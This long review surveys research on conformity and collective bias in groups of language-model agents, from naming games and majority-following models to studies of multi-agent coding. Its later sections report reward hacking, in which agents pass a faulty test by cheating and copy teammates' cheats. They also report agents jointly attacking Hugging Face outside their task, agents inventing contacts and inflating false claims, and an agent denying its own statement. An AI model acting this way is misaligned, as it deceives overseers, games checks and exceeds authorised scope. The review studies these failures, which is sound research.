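In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave both agents 100 points if their words matched and took away 50 if they didn't. They gave no reward for agreement across the whole group. After each game, both agents learned what their partner had chosen. Each agent remembered only its own last five games, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

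In populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters, every agent still ended up using the same letter. This took at most 15 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, and longer with the older Llama 2. Each round has as many games as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement in about the same number of rounds as those of 24. Agents tend to repeat a letter that has produced matches, so a letter with a small early lead can spread through the population even though no agent sees that lead.

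### A preference that first choices don't reveal

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models. Individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most of them picked A on their first move, and A always became the convention. But populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 still favoured particular letters, even though their agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move.

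Ashery and colleagues looked for the source in games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of first games, consistent with no preference. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

The difference arose because the agents responded unequally to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it would have chosen Q 85% of the time if it treated the letters alike, but it chose Q only 45% of the time.

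So these agents were unbiased only in that they had no preference before they started playing. A researcher could find the bias in a single agent by giving it invented histories, but not by asking for its first choice.

### Why larger populations are more predictable

Flint et al. used this idea to study much larger populations. With two possible words, an agent that remembers up to five games can be in 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every state, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. Small simulated populations closely matched populations of live agents, but the populations of thousands were only simulated.

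The words came in 11 socially loaded pairs, such as "her" and "his". Interaction could reverse preferences as well as amplify or create them. For example, Llama 3.1 70B agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". With all four models, individual agents had almost the same tendencies for "her" and "his", yet populations using Phi-4 and QwQ-32B converged on "her", while those using GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

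The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" when the alternative was "White". Individual agents had no preference between the two.

| Agents | Populations settling on "African" (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 72.0 |
| 100 | 98.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

Luck matters less in a large group. Suppose each agent independently has a 55% chance of picking a particular word. That word wins a majority 57% of the time among 3 agents, about 84% among 101 and 99.9% among 1,001. The naming game is more complicated because agents respond to one another, but chance differences average out in a similar way.

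Flint et al. also calculated what would happen in an infinitely large population, where luck plays no part. This mean-field theory tracks the share of the population in each memory state and assumes that partners meet in proportion to those shares, so the shares at one moment determine the shares at the next. Because all the agents start with empty memories, only one outcome is possible. A consensus on the other word would often be stable too, but an infinite population that starts with empty memories never reaches it.

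Above a certain population size, every consensus falls on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A test with 24 agents could therefore suggest that either word might win, even though a larger population would always choose the same one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that whether such a convention counts as a social norm can depend on population size, because above the threshold the same starting conditions never produce the other word.

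Predictable populations don't always reach agreement, however. Large Llama populations did not settle on either "less" or "more" because a consensus on either word would be unstable, as the mean-field calculation shows.

In each of these populations, all the agents ran on the same model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models in naming games across seven model families and found that the stronger model's word took over, although neither word was correct. It attributes this to agents repeating whichever word is most common in their memory, a tendency that is stronger in larger models. A model can therefore gain influence by being consistent.

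### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could change an established convention. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only the established word, then added committed agents that always used another. If there were enough committed agents, the whole population switched. Otherwise, it settled into a mixture of the two words.

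The number of committed agents needed to change a population's word depended on the model and on which word was already in use. Replacing a word the population disfavoured with the one it favoured took few committed agents. In one Llama 3 population of 48, about one agent (2%) was enough, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the disfavoured word without any. In a Llama 2 population, however, committed agents had to make up a majority of 67%.

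In controlled experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no common figure for models. Two models tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. In two others, the convention survived every minority tested, and in another two, no convention formed. A tipping point measured with one model and one pair of words is therefore weak evidence for where another population would tip.

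### The majority force

An agent in the naming game knows only what its recent partners chose. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed each agent the whole group's choices. A program picked one agent at a time, listed every other agent's current choice between two letters, and asked the agent which letter it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, no reward for matching and no instruction to agree. The program randomly swapped the letters' roles to cancel out any preference for either letter.

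The group's average opinion, m, is the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 50 agents are split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses the majority's option with a probability of 50% if β is 0, 58% if β is 0.8 and 65% if β is 1.5.

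If all the agents reconsidered at once, the new average opinion would be about tanh(βm). A majority can therefore last only if

m = tanh(βm)

With β at 0.8, an initial m of 0.2 falls to 0.16, then 0.13, and eventually to 0. With β at 1.5, it rises to 0.29, then 0.41, and levels off at about 0.86, which means that 93% of agents agree. A majority lasts only when β is above 1. Physicists use the same equation to describe how a magnet's atoms come to point in the same direction.

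Unanimity requires a stronger majority force (β). Even in a unanimous group, each agent picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models, β falls as the group grows. It drops below this threshold at the critical group size, beyond which the time needed to reach unanimity grows exponentially.

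An earlier version of the paper, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gives the following estimates.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

The versions tested all date from 2024, so these figures don't describe current models. Of the ten models, those that scored better on a broad knowledge test generally had larger critical sizes, which suggests that newer models would too.

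These limits also apply only to unanimity. A group of 1,000 agents with a β of 1.5 would fall far short of the threshold, yet a steady 93% of its members would agree, enough to decide a simple vote. The comparison with human groups, which the researchers put at roughly 200 members, is also loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw lists of choices.

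Larger groups had more trouble agreeing here, whereas in the naming game they usually agreed, and more predictably. One difference is that an agent in the naming game reads about five games regardless of population size, while these agents read a list as long as the group. List length can't be the whole explanation, because the models had no comparable trouble with simple counting tasks of different lengths. The naming game above also rewarded agents for matching, but agents can agree without explicit rewards. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game without them in which one label still came to dominate among 24 GPT-4o agents.

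### Majorities that go against the agents' own preference

Real options are rarely interchangeable. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". They added a bias, h, to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias h has the same effect as extra supporters. When h is 0.2, an agent facing an even split behaves like an unbiased agent facing a 60 to 40 majority.

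If the majority force is strong enough and the bias weak enough, a majority for either opinion can last, so the outcome depends heavily on the group's starting point. A majority can persist against a bias of up to about 0.14 when β is 1.5, and up to about 0.43 when β is 3.

For example, when groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved towards gender self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started on the side of biological sex classification, virtually all the groups stayed there. The bias towards "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" was so strong that groups always returned to renewable energy.

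Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could sustain a majority against the preferred side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. The researchers call this collective misalignment, meaning only that a group supports an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. The pairs include "cats" and "dogs", so a misaligned group isn't necessarily harmful.

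A temporary minority can also have a lasting effect. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and supported "biological sex classification" whatever the others chose. The ordinary agents switched sides and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. No agent remembered the intervention, but each still saw the majority it had created. In some cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10% of the group was enough.

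The design probably makes agents easier to sway than in an ordinary discussion. An agent saw neither its own previous choice nor any reasons for it, so it had no position to defend. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments, GPT-4.1 tended to keep its verdict once it had given one in a debate about a moral dilemma. Letting agents remember their own choices would show how much of the effect remains.

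### Debates that settle on a bias

The same mathematics can apply to debates among a few agents. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, predicts that a weak individual bias will grow into a group norm when

conformity × number of peers each agent sees ÷ temperature

exceeds roughly 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In a debate among ten agents, the change is gradual.

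Okawa tested this on two realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose stock portfolios, and groups of six identical agents judged which of two AI-written answers was better. At low temperatures, the groups settled on a biased choice within one or two rounds. The investors concentrated on American stocks, and GPT-3.5 judges favoured answers written by GPT-3.5. Investment returns and agreement with human judges were also lower than at higher temperatures. The judging task is especially useful here because human judgments provide an outside standard, which a choice between letters lacks.

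Lowering the temperature strengthens the effect of peers, but it also makes each agent more likely to choose the option it already prefers. An agent that picks an option 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it about 88% of the time at 0.1, even without seeing its peers' answers. To isolate the effect of interaction, one would have agents answer repeatedly at each temperature without seeing the others' answers.

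When Okawa estimated conformity from debates about gender stereotypes, the values for the GPT models were negative, so conformity may not explain why groups of these models became biased. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 did not substantially change how agents followed a majority.

The formula also implies that the group always pulls an agent more strongly when the agent sees more peers, whereas the majority force in most models weakened as groups grew. Both results may be right for different group sizes, since Okawa's debates involved far fewer agents.

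Mixing models is a promising way to reduce shared bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no shared bias, groups running on a single model ended between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the two realistic tasks.

### From arbitrary choices to right answers

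Having agents choose between arbitrary words is useful because it isolates the influence of other agents' choices. But it doesn't show that following the majority is a mistake, since doing so earns points in the naming game, and agents choosing between two meaningless letters have no other basis for choosing.

An agent that follows the majority in these tasks may behave differently when it has its own evidence. When choosing between letters, more capable models generally followed the majority more closely. In the recreated Music Lab experiment, where agents could read the songs' lyrics, more capable models were less influenced by popularity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues warn that collective misalignment is likely to get worse as models improve, but the song results are a reason to doubt this when agents can examine the options themselves.

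Researchers could extend the theory to questions with right answers by treating an agent's knowledge as a bias towards the truth. Okawa's equations include a bias term, although it was zero in the controlled experiments because those tasks had no right answer. The theory would then predict that groups recover from a wrong majority on easy questions but can remain stuck on hard ones. Measuring β and h on questions with known answers could test this prediction.

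Even then, the formula would apply best where agents see only one another's choices, as would the theory of information cascades. In the museum example, one agent's report that a bridge is closed could reasonably change everyone's answer, no matter how many agents supported another day.

Unanimity can also arise by chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* argues that agents in a naming game may agree because learning from one another amplifies random variation. It proposes comparing each result with a neutral model in which no option has an advantage. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake a word that spread by chance for one that the agents had good reason to choose.

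*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) applied a neutral model to 1,201 usernames that agents had invented on a real wiki. The names contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Research" and "Scout", but only 256 different ones. A simulation in which agents copied existing pieces and invented a new one 7% of the time produced 252 different pieces and a similar spread of popularity. Copying could therefore explain the pattern without any piece being better than another, but so could a tendency for similar models to invent similar names. Having the same agents choose usernames without access to the wiki would help distinguish the two explanations.

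## Do these dynamics appear when agents carry out long tasks?

Agents working on a long task write and run code, edit shared files and send messages for hours or days, and other agents can see what they did and whether it succeeded. An agent can therefore copy its peers' methods as well as their answers, including methods that its instructions forbid. In recent experiments, cheating on programming tasks spread quickly between agents, although their peers' example was only part of the reason. Teams also missed harms that a single agent would have noticed, because nobody checked the whole result.

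### A test that honest work fails

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write special cases for them. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong value.

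Vaid ran 17 experiments, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and registered the designs in advance. The total of 20,111 agents includes each agent once for every round it worked, and nearly half of that total comes from one experiment with 2,292 agents.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

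This contrast probably exaggerates the influence of teammates. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The teams whose records stayed honest may also have been given problems on which agents were less tempted to cheat.

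Vaid ran a fairer comparison by writing the record and varying how many accepted cheats it contained. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

One cheating teammate had most of the effect, and two more added little. On factual questions, by contrast, most of the agents that Ko and colleagues tested gave in only when a majority disagreed with them. If agents cheated mainly to fit in with the group, the number of cheating teammates should have mattered more.

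Not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Conformity, permission or a useful method?

An agent might copy a cheat because a teammate did it (conformity), because it learned from the "accepted" label that nobody enforces the rule, or because it learned from the code how to pass a test it had been failing. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by showing agents the same cheat and changing what the record said about it.

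Permission affected how often agents copied. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The sentence about grading led many agents to cheat even without an example.

But 68% is still a large share, and an expert check didn't stop the copying either. In another experiment, a reviewer agent read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict and still cheated in 59 of the 172 cases.

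Rejecting a cheating submission does little to prevent more cheating because the code stays in the record. An agent that reads it can run the visible tests and find that the method works, while its own correct program keeps failing. Automatic labelling also marked honest submissions "rejected", so agents couldn't tell from the label that cheating was worse than honest work. Seeing honest work fail also increased cheating, from none of the agents when the record was empty to 14% when it showed six failing teammates, none of whom had cheated. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

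The evidence of conformity is weaker. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed the method made no difference. Most of the spread therefore looks like agents learning what they can get away with and how to do it.

The tendency to cheat carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The influence seems to have come mostly from the earlier text still in the agent's context, with little passed on through the notes.

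### How far does cheating spread?

To see whether cheating could spread from one agent through a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

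On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though these networks also had a planted cheater. Exposure alone is evidently not enough to make a cheat spread, and two problems are too few to show how often that would happen.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, offer a formula that may help explain such differences. They consider a chain in which each agent reads examples of passing code from the agent before it. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing code changes at each step by a factor of roughly

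(examples read × chance of cheating after seeing one cheat among them) ÷ chance of solving the task honestly

Suppose an agent reads five examples, cheats 10% of the time when one of them is a cheat, and solves 40% of tasks honestly. The factor is 5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, so cheating grows. If the agent solves 80% of tasks honestly, the factor is about 0.63, and honest solutions crowd out the cheating. Vaid's tasks are an extreme case because no honest solution could pass.

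The two studies differ on which models are most susceptible. Hu and colleagues trained small models to cheat and showed their code to other models. After seeing five examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. GPT-5.5 cheated more when it could revise failed work. With ten examples, it cheated on 24.9% of the tasks it had initially failed. In Vaid's experiments, all the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The cheats and model versions differed between the studies, so neither result supports a general ranking of developers.

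Ideas unrelated to an agent's task seem easier to resist. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one of six coding agents tried to convert the others to a cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy over humans. Harmful causes spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

Warnings worked in Vaid's experiments too, but only before the cheat was accepted. When the record had no labels, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. In a separate comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record had no label. A plausible reason for the difference is that a cause distracts an agent from its task, while an accepted cheat helps the agent finish it.

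### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also cause harm without any agent copying another's bad conduct. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical standards less closely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. They suspected diffusion of responsibility, which they define as agents in a team failing to prevent a harm they would have prevented alone.

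In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

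(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = 1,445 dollars

Agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice. The researchers compared one agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five Claude models tested, so more capable models did not reliably have larger or smaller gaps.

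Srinivasan and colleagues looked for diffusion of responsibility by having another model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed patients coming to harm, and tried to fix the problem. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents that could have done them.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on sepsis. The difference was 18.4 points among runs matched on testing, 16.8 among runs also matched on noticing harm, and 3.9 among runs matched on attempting a fix as well. Together, the three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1, or 84%, of the gap.

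This is good evidence that weak checking matters, but the 84% isn't a measured causal effect. The researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the amount of checking, so runs with more checking may have differed in other ways. The model reading the transcripts also had each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

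The remedies test this more directly. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

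The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote the specification and shared it before dividing up the work. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy, though it closed only about two thirds of the gap on news. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, so it probably made each coder more cautious in its own part.

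Group chat helped some models but not others. Peer review among agents did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible and could fix problems anywhere did not reliably close it either. On sepsis, naming one agent as responsible worked better than making everyone responsible, as one would expect if responsibility had been diffusing.

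The human term may still imply too much because, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, a coder that ignores a problem outside its module may simply be following the manager's instructions. One could check this by giving a single module to an agent with no teammates and seeing whether it also overlooks failures elsewhere.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different users but shared a budget for running jobs overnight. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a lead to the Claude teams improved results at every size.

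Their simulated clinic helps distinguish failures to act from failures to share facts. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, and in some scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, one agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Claude Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Giving every agent specific instructions, including not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent serving everyone had a success rate of 84.3%.

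### Evidence from incidents

Some of the same behaviour has appeared outside experiments designed to produce it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

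*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review of this and other incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes an agent that justified continuing by citing "peers doing it". This may not show conformity because, as Anderson points out, agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% therefore describes a self-selected group from tens of thousands of agents. Many of them had also been given impossible tasks by mistake, much like the agents in Vaid's experiments.

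Training and weak oversight may also have contributed. According to Anderson, OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test, and the company believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Conformity also doesn't explain why some of the agents Wijk and colleagues describe risked failing their own tasks to gather information for a group working towards a goal that nobody had authorised.

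### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running public project in which agents running on different models each have a computer and pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, while sharing a group chat. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes how an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents accepted without checking that the list existed, though none of them had seen it, and the group lost more than eight hours.

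Copying could also help. In a competition to beat computer games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers set the same goal again without shared messages, agents stayed with the first game they found.

False claims can also become more exaggerated as agents pass them on. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International politely declined. The agents treated the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that claim in their memory for later messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

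In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur in a game, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped record, but the group came to doubt it. Some of that doubt was reasonable, because the game's rules allowed agents to deceive one another.

The Village shows that these things can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do. Each model has only one running copy, with its own accumulated memory, so an observer can't tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's history. Tekofsky also reports that models from late 2025 invented facts and lost track of their goals less often than those from earlier in the year. In the few trials where a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

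## How can these effects be measured and told apart?

Agents may agree at the end of a discussion because they had the same tendency from the start, because they changed their answers after reconsidering on their own, because a peer gave a good argument, or because they conformed. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that change one part of the discussion at a time.

### Agreement without influence

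In Anthropic's game-building trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. They ran on the same model and started at the same time, so they probably hadn't copied one another. A writing workshop provides better evidence that agents can make the same choice without copying, because agents in one run couldn't see what those in another had written. Several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

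Agents' private answers show how much agreement to expect without interaction. If 18 of 30 agents privately choose the same name, two agents picked at random will match at least (18 × 17) ÷ (30 × 29), or 35%, of the time. If agents that shared a forum also matched 35% of the time, the forum may have had no effect.

Shared tendencies also make a group's votes worth less. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions n agents are worth:

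n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between two agents' errors. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, even if they never communicate.

Communication can further reduce the number of independent opinions in a group. Batra and colleagues compared debates among three copies of a model with runs in which the three copies reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The debating copies ended up with close to one independent opinion, while the copies working alone stayed substantially more independent. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate, depending on the model. Both groups consisted of identical copies, so a shared tendency can't explain the difference.

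### A design that separates the explanations

The table sets out a series of comparisons, each of which rules out a different explanation.

| Step | Procedure | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Ask every agent alone before any exchange | Agreement that existed from the start |
| Self-revision baseline | Show each agent only its own answer and ask again | Changes that happen without peers |
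| Bare answers | Show the peers' answers without reasons | Argument as the cause of a change |
| Answers with reasons | Show the same answers with the peers' reasons | The bare answers as the cause of any further changes |
| Mirrored speaking orders | Repeat each discussion in reverse order | An advantage that comes only from an agent's position |
| One agent with all the information | Give a single agent every member's facts | A task that is too hard even with all the facts |
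| Repeated runs | Repeat every condition several times | Chance |

The self-revision, bare-answer and reasons conditions should all start from the same private answer, each in a fresh context so that what an agent reads in one condition can't affect its answer in another. The prompts should differ only in the material from peers.

Running the agents in both an order and its mirror image separates an agent's persuasiveness from the effect of its position in the order. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the strong agent's influence share averaged 69% over the two orders. That average describes its influence when neither side has the better position, and the difference in its share between the two orders is the effect of position.

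### A worked example

Suppose a group of agents starts with 120 right answers. The agents lose 12 of them when they reconsider alone, 36 when they see wrong answers from their peers, and 48 when the peers also give reasons.

| Condition | Right answers lost | Increase | Likely source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 12 | 12 | Being asked again |
| Wrong bare answers | 36 | 24 | The peers' answers |
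| Wrong answers with reasons | 48 | 12 | The peers' reasons |

Of the 48 losses in the last condition, 12 would have happened anyway, 24 come from the peers' answers and 12 from their reasons. A researcher who skipped the baseline would attribute all 36 losses in the middle row to the peers' answers, although the comparison supports only 24.

This subtraction assumes that the agents lose the same 12 correct answers when they reconsider, whether or not they see their peers' answers. That may be false, because a peer's obvious mistake could remind an agent why its own answer was right. Suppose only 4 of the 12 answers lost when agents reconsidered alone are also among the 36 lost with peers. The peers' answers then overturned 32 answers that survived reconsideration alone and saved 8 that did not. The difference is still 24, so the researcher has to track each answer through every condition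 to detect both effects.

One self-revision run still isn't enough. If an agent has a 10% chance of losing a right answer each time it reconsiders, about 11 of the 108 right answers that survived the first run would be lost in a second, even without peers. A researcher who ran the baseline only once might count those 11 as conformity. Repeating the baseline shows how many losses to expect by chance.

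The number of questions a model answers correctly at the start also affects how to interpret its conformity rate. *LLMs Trust Their Own* counts conformity only on questions that a model first solved alone, and warns that a low rate may mean either that the model resists its peers or that it had few correct answers to abandon.

### Changes with and without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used much of this design. Five GPT-4o agents privately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers analysed the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then reconsidered its private answer in three separate conditions: alone, with only its peers' answers, and with their answers and reasons.

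The researchers call a change strict conformity when an agent keeps its answer after reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing answers without the reasons behind them. They call it "reasoning-only peer adoption" when the agent keeps its answer in both of those cases and switches only after reading the reasons. The table lists all five categories and shows whether the changes helped.

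| Category | Pairs | Share (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | 487 | 9.4 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4 | – | – | – |

Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when reconsidered without peers, 960 (29.3%) showed strict conformity. This measure may miss some conformity because it excludes answers that changed without peers, even if peers would also have changed them.

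Simple subtraction would have given a much lower figure. Agents changed 46.8% of their answers after seeing peers' bare answers and 37.0% when reconsidering alone, a difference of 513 answers. But agents changed 1,094 answers after seeing bare answers that they had kept when reconsidering alone, and kept 581 that they had changed alone. As in the worked example, seeing peers' answers thus made agents more likely to change some answers and less likely to change others.

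Subtraction fails for Qwen3-Plus. The model changed 74.1% of its answers when reconsidering alone and only 47.8% after seeing peers' bare answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second would give a conformity estimate of minus 26 percentage points. Yet Hao and colleagues found 169 cases of strict conformity among the roughly 437 answers the model kept when reconsidering alone. They suggest that peers' answers made an unstable model less erratic but still drew it towards those answers.

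The baseline also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its MMLU-Pro answers without peers, so a baseline measured with one model or prompt is a poor guide to the baseline for another.

Whether agents' answers improve or worsen depends partly on whether a peer has the right answer. Of the wrong answers that agents kept after reconsidering, 49.2% came from agents with no correct peer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal support for their own answers, and counted corrections only where at least one peer was right. After seeing only their peers' answers, agents with a wrong answer switched to the right one 33.1% of the time, and agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. In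 this comparison, GPT-4o was easier to correct than to mislead, unlike the smaller models that Qu and colleagues tested.

Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was 77.35% accurate both after the agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read their peers' reasons, so decisions did not improve with more revisions.

### The peer or the text?

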